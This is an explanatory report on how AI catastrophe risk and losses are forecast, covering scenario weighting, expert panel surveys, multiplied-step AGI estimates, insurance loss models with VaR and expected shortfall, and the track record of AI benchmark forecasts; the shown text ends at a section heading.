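In an invented example with three AI factors, each factor has only two states, so the table gives the net push towards one of them.

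| Present state | Push towards fast AI progress | Push towards high US–China rivalry | Push towards a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress is fast | – | +2 | +1 |
| Progress is slow | – | −2 | −1 |
| Rivalry is high | +2 | – | −2 |
| Rivalry is low | −2 | – | +2 |
| A treaty exists | −1 | −1 | – |
| No treaty exists | +1 | +1 | – |

Only two of the eight combinations are consistent. One has fast progress, high rivalry and no treaty, and the other has slow progress, low rivalry and a treaty. A simulation that starts from any other combination changes factors to their highest-scoring states until the scenario settles or begins to repeat.

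Ross and Ross add chance by running this process many times with different scores. Each score varies around the panel's estimate, with a standard deviation of 0.2 when confidence is highest and 1.5 when it is lowest. The spread grows by half between 2025 and 2050. Random shocks can also change a factor's state. Each run produces one path in five-year steps.

In the invented example, fast progress and high rivalry together give a treaty a score of +1 − 2 = −1, so there is no treaty. Suppose these two scores vary independently and follow normal distributions. A treaty appears when the total is positive, which happens in about one run in 5,000 if the experts are very confident in both scores, and in almost a third of runs if they have the lowest confidence in both. The experts' confidence in their scores therefore determines how often a treaty appears, without any evidence about how often rival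 powers sign treaties.

Ross (2026), in *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes*, warns that the share of simulation runs reaching an outcome is not the probability of that outcome, and that the method doesn't provide a cautious upper limit on risk. He uses the method to find out why results differ, comparing runs with one large shock, runs with a different set of influences, runs in which the influences are uncertain, and runs with only ordinary random disturbances. If a treaty appeared only after a large shock, such as a major AI accident, a government could learn that from the comparison but not from a single range of outcomes.

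The scores also need a credible source. Ross and Ross had one language model play all five members of their expert panel and argue until they agreed. This produces a matrix with little effort, but the five opinions are not independent because they all come from the same model.

### Forecasts within a scenario

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel combines stories with probabilities more directly. The organisers describe a scenario for AI in 2030 and ask what would happen if it came true. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) presents the panel's ninth survey, from May and June 2026. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. These are the median experts' forecasts:

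| Forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| AI's share of all catastrophic risk by 2100 | About 30% | 67% |
| Reported cybercrime losses in 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| Reported cybercrime losses in 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| Reported cybercrime losses in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

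A catastrophe here is an event that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The institute describes the risk as roughly five times higher with rapid progress. This is right for 2050 and 2100, but by 2030 the risk is more than twelve times higher. Forecasters disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before one killed so many people.

The cybercrime figures are losses reported to the FBI, which came to nearly $21 billion in 2025. Experts also give a one-in-four chance that losses reach $93 billion or more in 2031 if AI progress is rapid. Many expect AI-enabled deception, such as deepfakes and personalised messages, to be a main cause.

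The political forecast also covers a wider range of outcomes if AI progress is rapid. Two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, are currently classed as authoritarian, and the median expert expects about the same number in 2040. If progress is rapid, the median expert gives a roughly 25% chance of at least four and a 5% chance of at least five.

The survey also asked about a much smaller disaster without specifying a scenario. The median expert gives a 62% chance that an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters give 70% and the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters both give a 50% chance that such an event, if it occurs, happens by 2035. Multiplying the experts' medians gives an unconditional chance of about 31% by that year, although a product of medians is only approximate.

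Another question was when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. On 12 June, just after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. This did not count because Anthropic had already released them, so anyone using the forecast to plan for government intervention would need to consider such cases separately.

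### Weighting the scenarios

To get an unconditional probability, a forecaster multiplies the risk in each scenario by the scenario's probability and adds the results:

P(catastrophe) = Σ P(scenario) × P(catastrophe, given the scenario)

The scenarios must not overlap, and their probabilities must add up to 100%. As an illustration, suppose rapid progress has a 25% chance and slow progress has 75%. The risk by 2100 is then

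0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%

Rapid progress is the less likely scenario, but it contributes 2.5 of the 4 percentage points of risk. A planner who considered only the more likely scenario would use 2% and underestimate the risk by half. With the same weights, the risk is 2% by 2050 and 0.31% by 2030, and about four-fifths of the 2030 figure comes from the rapid scenario.

Real scenario probabilities are harder to apply. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the ninth survey gives no probabilities for the scenarios and no results for a third scenario, moderate progress, which other surveys include. The institute reports that in the panel's first survey, in 2025, the average expert predicted that 23% of panellists would eventually choose rapid progress as the best description of 2030 and 28% would choose slow progress. That leaves 49% for moderate progress, but all three figures are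 predicted shares of a vote, not probabilities.

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked a separate group of respondents for the probability of each scenario. Economists gave an average of 38.6% to slow progress, 47.4% to moderate and 14.0% to rapid. Superforecasters gave 12.6% to rapid.

A reader can still calculate a range by assuming the risk with moderate progress is between 2% and 10%. The economists' weights then give a catastrophe risk of 3.1% to 6.9% by 2100, and treating the panel's predicted vote shares as probabilities gives 3.8% to 7.8%. Publishing the forecasts for moderate progress would therefore narrow the result more than settling which set of weights is better.

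Both calculations also combine one group's scenario probabilities with another group's estimates of risk. It would be better to ask each person for both and calculate that person's total before pooling the answers. Karger and colleagues asked their respondents for scenario probabilities and for conditional and unconditional forecasts of the economy, then checked that these were compatible. For example, if someone gives a 2% risk in one scenario and 10% in the other, an overall forecast of 12% can't be right. Respondents who failed the checks could revise their answers.

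A weighted average of the scenarios' medians is not generally the median of the combined distribution. To find the combined percentiles, the forecaster should average the scenarios' probabilities of exceeding a stated amount, weighted by the chance of each scenario. If rapid progress has a 25% chance, and cybercrime losses would then have a 25% chance of reaching $93 billion in 2031, the rapid scenario contributes 0.25 × 25%, or about 6%, to the overall chance of losses that high. The slow scenario raises the total to about 10% if the logarithm of losses follows a normal distribution with the same spread in both scenarios.

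### Conditional differences and causes

The panel forecast a 10% risk of catastrophe by 2100 if AI progress is rapid and a 2% risk if it is slow. Slowing progress would not necessarily reduce the risk by that much, because futures with rapid progress may differ from the others in many other ways.

As an invented example, suppose there is a 50% chance of an arms race. Progress is rapid in 90% of futures with a race and 10% of futures without one. The risk of catastrophe is 10% with a race and 1% without, however fast AI progresses. The risk given rapid progress is then 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 1% = 9.1%, and the risk given slow progress is 1.9%. These figures are almost the same as the panel's, but in this example slowing AI without ending the race would not change the risk.

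The experts expect cybercrime losses in 2026 to be 24% higher if AI progress by 2030 turns out to be rapid. AI systems built in 2030 can't cause losses in 2026, so the condition must also involve differences before 2030. If progress is rapid, AI is presumably already improving faster in 2026, and perhaps companies and governments are behaving differently.

Many forecasters, both optimists and pessimists, argued in their written explanations that speed causes some of the danger because faster progress leaves policy and society less time to adapt. This is plausible, but their argument doesn't measure the effect. To estimate the effect of a slowdown, the institute could describe a specific policy that slows AI and ask forecasters for the risk with and without it, holding present conditions fixed. Their answers would still be judgements about cause and effect.

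### Should scenarios have probabilities?

The Centre for Future Generations considered assigning probabilities to its scenarios but decided not to. It wanted policymakers to think about each future and the decisions that might lead there, not about which future was most likely. This has some merit, since a minister who learns that a scenario has a 5% chance may stop reading. But ministers with limited budgets have to decide how much to spend on each danger, and they will probably make up their own probabilities if none are published.

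Adding probabilities to scenarios can also reveal disagreements that the scenarios alone would hide. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, participants concerned about AI put the chance that it causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while sceptics put it at 0.12%. Both groups could have agreed that such a catastrophe was possible without discovering that their estimates differed by a factor of more than 160.

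Conditional forecasts can show where a disagreement comes from. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they expected different effects from highly capable AI, and much less because they disagreed about how soon it would exist. Under rapid progress, the economists' median forecast for annual US economic growth in 2045–2049 was 3.5% and the AI experts' was 5.3%, a difference that more evidence about AI capabilities would do little to settle.

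The main objection is that probabilities adding up to 100% suggest the scenarios cover every possible outcome. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the panel's slowest scenario already assumes a lot of progress. In that scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots can load dishwashers in some homes. None of the scenarios describes AI hardly improving, and the post's author worries that this leads respondents to expect more progress.

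One of the panel's organisers replied that respondents choose the best-matching scenario, so "slow" includes any progress slower than that scenario describes. More scenarios would also make the survey longer and the answers worse. Some panellists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

The best-match rule is a sensible way to classify futures, but it makes the forecasts harder to combine. The probability of rapid progress includes futures in which AI goes far beyond the scenario's description, while a respondent estimating the risk may picture only the scenario as written. If the risk is higher in those futures, the combined figure will be too low because it omits some of the tail risk.

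A forecaster can reduce this problem by adding "none of these" to the list. If that category gets a 20% weight and a 10% risk of catastrophe, and the original two scenarios keep their relative weights, the total in the illustration rises from 4% to 5.2%. The 10% is a guess, but a forecaster who leaves the category out in effect assumes that its probability is zero.

Precise numbers can also make a forecast seem better supported than it is. *AI Risk and Policy Forecasts*, by Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute (FLI, a non-profit that works on risks from AI), contains forecasts based on four scenarios for 2030, but only five or six people answered the average question. Metaculus and FLI warned readers not to treat the results as fully authoritative. It would be reasonable to show such a forecast as a range and check whether a decision would change anywhere within it.

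### Multiplying many steps

Some forecasters break a scenario into necessary steps and multiply the probabilities of those steps. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, used this method for a contest that asked about AI able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They took this to require large-scale deployment, including cheap robots. Each probability in the table is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded.

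| Step by 2043 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running AGI costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies invent and mass-produce cheap, capable robots | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Human regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
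| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
| Wars do not derail progress | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.4% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 0.4% |

The result is very sensitive to small changes that apply to every step. Ten steps at 58% each also give about 0.4%, but at 80% each they give 11%, and at 90% they give 35%. Changing only a few steps may still leave the probability low. A reader who is certain of the first two steps and accepts the estimates for the other eight gets 1.7%.

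The method understates the probability if a forecaster doesn't take the earlier successes fully into account. In an invented example, there is a 30% chance that AGI is easy, in which case each of ten steps has a 90% chance of success. Otherwise each has a 44% chance. The overall chance for any single step is 58%, and multiplying ten of those gives 0.4%. The true chance that all ten succeed is

0.3 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.7 × 0.44¹⁰ = 10.5%

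Simply multiplying the steps' probabilities gives a result 25 times too low, because success at one step is evidence that AGI is easy, so the other steps become more likely to succeed. After five successes, the chance of the sixth is 87% rather than 58%.

It's also a mistake to treat a step as necessary when there is another way to reach the goal. For instance, if AI could transform the economy without cheap robots, a 60% chance of inventing them should not reduce the forecast by 40%.

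Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated both objections. They admit that any method that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but they argue that theirs is fair. They chose general steps that don't depend on a particular algorithm, and they adjusted for earlier successes. If transformative AGI is close, they expect chip factories and power plants to be built much faster than otherwise. They also expect a higher risk of regulation and war, because governments would feel threatened, so some of their adjustments lower the result. And they count a setback only if it delays AGI past 2043. Their 5% for depressions, for example, is a 10% chance of a depression multiplied by a 50% chance that it causes such a delay.

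This is a good defence of the structure, but it can't show that the adjustments are large enough. By the tenth step, a forecaster has to imagine a future in which nine uncertain events have already happened, and could easily assume conditions too close to today's. One check is to estimate the probability of the final outcome directly as well. The contest's judges had put it between about 10% and 45%, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say their own result was much lower than their intuition. A forecaster who gave equal weight to their 0.4% and to a direct estimate of 10% would arrive at 5.2%, nearly all of it from the direct estimate.

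## How are the largest losses from AI estimated?

Analysts use loss models, which come mainly from insurance and engineering, to estimate how much an AI catastrophe would cost and how much damage several smaller disasters could do together. The probability of a catastrophe does not show either amount. A loss model simulates how many harmful events occur in a given period and how much each one costs.

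### Frequency and severity

*Dark Speculation* (2025) uses a standard insurance model, the compound Poisson process, as a simple way to think about catastrophic losses from advanced AI. The total loss in a year is

L = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

where N is the number of events and each Z is the cost of one event. N follows a Poisson distribution, which applies when events occur independently and at a constant average rate. In each run of a Monte Carlo simulation, the analyst draws the number of events, draws a cost for each and adds the costs.

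The average yearly loss is the event rate times the average cost per event, but very different risks can have the same average. Suppose minor AI accidents cost $1 billion each and happen once a year on average, while major ones cost $100 billion each and happen once a century on average. Both cause an average loss of $1 billion a year. The 95% expected shortfall (ES), which is the average loss in the worst 5% of years, is about $3.5 billion for the minor accidents and $20 billion for the major ones. *CENTRY* (2026), a preprint on monitoring AI risk, defines risk as the expected harm over a stated period, which makes the two kinds of accident equally risky.

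### From a scenario to a loss

To use a loss model, an analyst has to get the frequencies and costs from somewhere. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios. The analyst lists combinations of attacker, target and type of attack, then keeps a realistic and representative few. For cyberattacks, there were 560 combinations.
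2. Break each scenario into quantities that experts can estimate.
3. Estimate those quantities for a world without AI, using past incidents and expert review.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI can do, usually its scores on benchmarks.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Fit a probability distribution to each answer and run a Monte Carlo simulation.

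For deliberate misuse, the quantities combine as follows:

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

In a hypothetical example, 100 attackers each make 10 attempts a year, each attempt has a 2% chance of success, and each success causes $500,000 of damage. The expected loss is $10 million a year. If AI raises all four quantities by half, the expected loss rises to about $51 million, because 1.5⁴ is about 5. A company that measured only the chance of success would miss most of that increase.

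An attack usually has several steps that must all work, so its chance of success is the product of the steps' probabilities. Experts estimate each probability assuming the previous step succeeded. To check that the reviewers in step 3 were paying attention, the team secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three.

In step 6, each run takes all of its estimates from one randomly chosen expert. This matters because an expert who expects AI to help attackers a lot will probably give high estimates for every quantity. Suppose one expert thinks AI leaves all four quantities unchanged and another thinks it triples each of them. The loss in each run is then either unchanged or 81 times as large, and the average is 41 times the original loss. If the simulation picked an expert separately for each quantity, the average would be only 16 times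 the original loss, and the 81-fold increase would appear in one run in 16 instead of one in two.

### Nine models of cyber misuse

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to sabotage of infrastructure and espionage by states. Each model has three levels of AI capability. At the lowest level, attackers get no real help from AI. The middle level is the state of the art in October 2025, when the best systems solved about 55% of tasks on one of two benchmarks and 12.5% on the other. At the highest level, AI can reliably solve every task on both.

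AI at the 2025 level raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios, and AI that solved both benchmarks raised it further. In the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, expected losses were lower with 2025 AI than without it. Murray and colleagues attribute these lower figures partly to how they obtained the estimates. Nine human experts estimated AI's effect for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight, a language model answered in the roles of five experts. It sometimes replaced a wide, lopsided range with a narrow, symmetrical one, which lowered the average.

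In the one scenario with both human and language model estimates, the probabilities were close, but the language model's estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Because the risk model multiplies these quantities together, the resulting increases in total risk differed, sometimes by a factor of ten or more. An insurer or regulator would therefore get very different answers depending on whose estimates it used. The team describes its results as illustrative and advises against using the exact numbers for decisions.

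In almost every scenario, the distribution of losses became wider as AI became more capable. Some of this widening occurs simply because the losses are larger. If AI triples every possible loss, the spread triples too, but uncertainty relative to the size of the losses stays the same. Murray and colleagues rescaled the distributions for ransomware attacks on small companies to compare their shapes. The human experts' distribution still developed a heavier tail as capability rose, while the language model's showed no clear pattern. The evidence that relative uncertainty grows therefore comes from nine people and one scenario. Such growth is still plausible, because the experts were estimating the effects of abilities that no AI had at the time.

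### How a loss model can miss its tail

The distributions in these nine models describe uncertainty about the average yearly loss, not the range of losses that could occur in a particular year. If every expert agreed that the major accidents in the earlier illustration cost $100 billion and happen once a century, the average yearly loss would be $1 billion, with no uncertainty. Averaging the worst 5% of the distribution for the average yearly loss would therefore give $1 billion, even though the ES of yearly losses is $20 billion.

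An analyst can avoid this mistake with two nested simulations. The outer one draws an event rate and a distribution of costs from an expert's beliefs, and the inner one simulates the events in a year. Murray and colleagues mention this extension but leave it out for simplicity. They also warn that their method probably underestimates risk when a few very large events cause most of the damage, and recommend modelling those events separately. Their curve for damages adds to the problem because it has a maximum, which the software fits to each expert's answers, and no run can produce a loss above it.

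Some analysts deliberately exclude the tail from their estimates. Enríquez (2025), in *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach*, simulated a company's yearly losses from an attack that corrupts the data behind an AI hiring system. Across 1,000 runs, the 10th percentile loss was $30,743 and the 90th was $87,879. Because the extremes seemed unstable, Enríquez kept only the losses between those two percentiles and took the 95th percentile of the remaining losses, which was $81,589.

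That figure is lower than the original p90. In the full set of runs it is about the 86th percentile (10% + 0.95 × 80%), so losses would exceed the figure labelled 95% in roughly one year in seven. ES would average the worst 50 runs, all of which this method discards. Enríquez was right that a thousand runs give an unstable estimate of the extremes, but running more simulations would have been better.

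### Losses that happen together

The compound Poisson model treats events as independent, which is a poor assumption when many companies use the same few AI models. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) reports an insurance broker's concern that insurers can absorb a large loss from one customer but can't easily price a failure at an AI provider that affects many customers at once. Insuring more customers doesn't solve this because, as *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) points out, a faulty model update affects every customer of the same provider.

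In an invented example, an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million because its AI fails. In one version, the failures are independent. In the other, each company's AI has a 0.5% chance of failing on its own, and there is a 0.5% chance that a shared fault hits all 1,000.

| Measure | Independent failures | Shared fault possible |
|---|---|---|
| Mean yearly loss | $10 million | $10 million |
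| 95% VaR | $15 million | $9 million |
| 95% ES | $17 million | $109 million |

The possibility of a shared fault lowers value at risk (VaR) but raises expected shortfall (ES) more than sixfold. An insurer that looked only at the mean and VaR would think the second portfolio was at least as safe as the first. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* recommends private insurance for ordinary failures and a separate public or pooled fund for shared ones. This division seems right because an insurer that is solvent in most years could go bankrupt just when all its customers need to be paid.

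If the analyst can't identify a specific shared cause, a copula can represent the dependence instead. A copula is a function that joins separate distributions into one. For two losses, with F₁ and F₂ giving the chance that each is no greater than a stated amount, the joint distribution is

F(x₁, x₂) = C(F₁(x₁), F₂(x₂))

where C is the copula. In a simulation, the analyst draws a pair of linked percentiles from C, then looks up the loss at each percentile in its own distribution. If the copula produces the 99th percentile for both, both losses are extreme in that run.

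The most common choice is the Gaussian copula, which links the percentiles as if they came from two correlated normal variables. The t copula adds a parameter, the degrees of freedom, and low values make joint extremes more likely. The table gives the chance that one loss is extreme if the other is, assuming a correlation of 0.5 and, for the t copula, four degrees of freedom.

| Dependence | Both at the 1-in-100 level | Both at the 1-in-1,000 level |
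|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1% | 0.1% |
| Gaussian copula | 13% | 5% |
| t copula | 29% | 26% |

In a Gaussian copula, a model of how losses are linked, the link weakens as the losses become more extreme. This makes it unsuitable for AI failures with a shared cause, which would probably be more closely linked in a disaster than on an ordinary day. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) says there are too few records of AI catastrophes to estimate directly how closely extreme losses are linked, so analysts can only infer it from events such as cloud outages.

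When a shared cause is known, it is usually better to model it explicitly. For example, Murray and colleagues suggest adding the attacker's skill as a factor that affects several steps of an attack. Experts can debate how skilled attackers are, but few could say whether a copula should have four or eight degrees of freedom.

### A worked comparison with and without AI

*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) uses these tools to calculate VaR and ES for an invented business that forecasts demand, picks goods in a warehouse and delivers them. Perrier assumes that AI usually does each job better than the existing method but occasionally fails badly.

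Perrier models the business in two ways. One joins the three stages with a Gaussian copula. The other is a Markov chain, in which the business moves between normal operation, minor failure and major failure, and the chance of each move depends only on its present state. These are the results, in arbitrary units that are not comparable between the two models:

| Model | Use of AI | Mean | 95% VaR | 95% ES |
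|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copula | None | 12.97 | 42.84 | 50.45 |
| Copula | Partial | 10.86 | 37.78 | 44.82 |
| Copula | Full | 11.83 | 30.58 | 63.09 |
| Markov chain | None | 39.57 | 91.44 | 129.83 |
| Markov chain | Partial | 40.36 | 127.64 | 165.64 |
| Markov chain | Full | 43.94 | 166.60 | 210.77 |

In the copula model, full use of AI has the lowest VaR and the highest ES, so a manager would choose it based on VaR but reject it based on ES. In the Markov chain, AI makes all three measures worse. Perrier concludes that AI typically lowers the average loss and makes the tail heavier, but only the copula model supports the claim about the average.

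The copula model's total is also a strange measure of loss, because it appears to add the forecasting error, a percentage that can be negative, to the time that picking and delivery take. Without AI, the average values for the three stages are 0, 10 and 3.1, which add up to almost exactly the reported mean. A forecast that is badly wrong in one direction therefore reduces the total. Much of the fall in VaR comes from Perrier's assumption that AI cuts the standard deviation of forecasting errors from 15 to 10. The example shows clearly that VaR and ES can lead to different conclusions about AI, but it isn't evidence about which effect to expect in practice.

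### Borrowing from a comparable process

Companies have few records of serious AI failures, so Perrier proposes borrowing a "lookalike" distribution from a similar process. For a warehouse robot controlled by AI, an analyst could start with the picking times of older machines and add a small chance ε of an extreme failure:

F_AI(t) = (1 − ε)F(t) + εG(t)

Here F(t) is the chance that an older machine finishes within time t, and G(t) is the same chance when there is an extreme failure. As the company collects data, the analyst re-estimates the distribution and tests whether its shape still fits.

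A borrowed distribution should work well for ordinary delays, because the company will soon have enough data to correct a bad guess. But if the robot fails catastrophically once in 1,000 picks on average, there is a 37% chance that the first 1,000 picks include no such failure, in which case the distribution would appear to fit. After 1,000 picks without a catastrophe, an analyst can rule out only failure rates above about 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

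The severity of rare failures is as hard to borrow as their frequency. Analysts often describe it with a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of a loss above x falls in proportion to x^(−a). For this distribution,

ES = VaR × a/(a − 1)

as long as a is greater than 1. If the comparable process has a = 3, its ES is 1.5 times its VaR. If AI failures have a = 1.5, their ES is three times VaR. An analyst who borrowed the first figure would underestimate ES by half even with the correct VaR.

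Three more things can make a comparison misleading:

- **The damage may have a different limit.** A cloud outage is a reasonable model for an AI service becoming unavailable. It is a poor model for an AI agent that keeps taking harmful actions, because an outage stops the work and the agent doesn't. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* uses the American trading firm Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million through automated trading, as a guide to very large losses. That case proves that software can cause a loss of this size, but not that it can't cause a larger one.
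- **The failures may be linked in a different way.** A distribution that fits one robot perfectly says nothing about whether 1,000 robots with the same software will fail on the same day. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* considers the 2020 attack on the software supplier SolarWinds the closest comparison for a fault at an AI provider. It captures how one supplier can expose many customers, but a fault in an AI model needs no attacker, so the frequency of such attacks is a poor guide to the frequency of faults.
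- **The AI may change.** *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) expects insurers' tables of AI failures to go out of date quickly. Last year's version of an AI system is itself only a comparable process.

Perrier gives the AI forecaster a 2% chance of an extreme error, but these "extreme" errors are usually smaller than its ordinary ones. Their distribution has a mean of 3.7, while the ordinary errors average about 8 in size.

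Perrier also suggests asking a language model to invent observations and fitting the distribution to them. This might reveal a kind of failure that the analyst had missed, but a thousand invented observations contain no more evidence about real failures than the model's first output. A better test is to repeat the calculation with several comparable processes and publish the range of ES. If the ES values based on cloud outages and supply-chain attacks differ by a factor of ten, much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of comparison.

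### Losses over 20 years

The loss models above cover one year or one business process. An analyst can't turn them into long-range forecasts by repeating the same year, because AI will become more capable and its rate of progress will affect losses in every year. A model with a constant event rate, such as the one in *Dark Speculation*, leaves out this effect.

Suppose, for example, that the chance of a severe AI event is 0.5% a year in a slow world and 4% a year in a fast one, and that the two worlds are equally likely. One forecaster uses the average chance, 2.25%, for all 20 years. Another picks one of the two worlds at random for each run and uses that world's yearly chance for all 20 years. In the table, at most one severe event can happen each year.

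| Result over 20 years | Constant 2.25% | Slow or fast world |
|---|---|---|
| No severe event | 63.4% | 67.3% |
| One | 29.2% | 23.0% |
| Two | 6.4% | 7.5% |
| Three or more | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| Expected number | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 95% VaR | 2 events | 2 events |
| 95% ES | 2.2 events | 2.5 events |

The expected number of events is the same in both forecasts, but the second gives a higher chance of no events and more than twice the chance of three or more. Most of the runs with several events come from the fast world, which the constant rate in the first forecast averages with the rest.

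The difference would not appear in a one-year model, since both forecasters give a 2.25% chance for the first year. If a severe event happens in that year, the chance that this is the fast world rises from 50% to 89%, because 4/(4 + 0.5) = 0.89. The chance of another event in the second year is then 3.6%, while the forecaster with the constant rate would still say 2.25%.

A simulation must therefore draw the world once per run. If it draws a new world every year, each year again has an independent 2.25% chance of an event, which gives the constant-rate forecast. This mistake is easy to make in code, and the expected loss would still look correct.

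Leaving out the shared driver understates the 95% ES by about 12% when there is only one source of loss. The error is much larger for a government or insurer exposed to many sources. Suppose there are 100 sources, each with the same yearly chances, and their events are independent once the world is known. Both forecasts have an expected total of 45 events. The constant-rate forecast gives a 95% ES of about 59 events, because good and bad luck mostly cancel across so many sources. The forecast with the shared driver gives about 96, because a bad world raises the chances for every source at once.

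Faster progress could also make each event more damaging. Suppose there is again a single source, and an event costs $100 billion in the slow world and $300 billion in the fast one. The 95% ES of the 20-year loss is then about $760 billion. A forecaster who used the constant rate and the average cost per event, $278 billion, would get about $615 billion, even though the expected loss is the same in both calculations.

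In a full model, each run would have its own path of AI capability instead of one of two fixed rates. Methods for forecasting arrival dates can supply those paths. For each year, the analyst would need to estimate how often severe events occur and how much they cost, given what AI can do, how widely people use it and how good defences are. Murray and colleagues' nine models could be a starting point for cyberattacks, but they include almost nothing on how defenders adapt. Their estimates also go no further than AI that can solve every task on two benchmarks.

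The analyst also has to make assumptions about how people would respond to a disaster. If a severe event leads governments to restrict AI, later events become less likely, and three might rarely occur even in the fast-progress scenario. If it mainly leads rival countries to speed up their own development, the next event could come sooner. Data on past losses can't establish which response is more likely, so a 20-year forecast should report expected shortfall under both.

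## How accurate have such forecasts been, and how can their tails be checked?

Nobody can yet score a forecast of AI in 2050, so the record consists mostly of forecasts made a few months to a few years ahead. Older long-range predictions are not encouraging. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions of AI's arrival, which found that experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from past predictions that had failed.

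### Benchmark scores from 2021 to 2025

In August 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt started a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind, with a $5,000 prize pool for each of four benchmarks. Forecasters predicted the best AI score on each benchmark as of 30 June in each of the next four years. The best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, was then 6.9%, and the forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022. Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022) reports that the actual score was 50.3%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, they expected 57% and the actual score was 68%. Both results were far in the upper tail of the forecasts. Video recognition also improved somewhat faster than expected, but resistance to images designed to fool AI improved more slowly than expected.

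The 50.3% score came out on the day the question closed, so one more day's delay would have made the MATH forecast look much better. Hypermind also limited how wide a distribution people could enter, but Lifland, who took part, thought the MATH score would very likely have been above his 95th percentile even without that limit. Steinhardt had also paid the forecasting group Samotsvety for a MATH forecast without the limit, and the 2022 score was at about the 75th percentile of its forecast for 2026.

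Forecasters did better the following year. Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) reports that the MATH result was at the 41st percentile of his own forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th. The Metaculus crowd did about as well as he did, but Hypermind's forecasters missed badly on MMLU again.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also asked about benchmarks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. On AI the experts did better, though both groups underestimated progress. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they assigned to the scores that AI achieved:

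| Benchmark | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |

### Forecasts for 2025

At the end of 2024, the AI Digest began a survey that asked people to forecast AI progress over the next year. Epoch AI reviewed the answers of its 421 respondents, half of whom expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. These were the median forecasts:

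| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.625% |

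Epoch AI described the OSWorld forecast as fairly close, based on a score of 66.3%, but the forecast missed the corrected score by almost 13 percentage points. The revenue forecast was the most surprising error. Many respondents assumed revenue would double or triple, as it had in earlier years, but it grew about 4.8-fold. One respondent wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue.

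The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of its models' dangers. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, so these forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50% each time. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, so nobody could score the question about it. Three questions are too few to judge anyone's skill, but they illustrate the problem that a company can decide how questions about it resolve.

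### The pace of AI 2027

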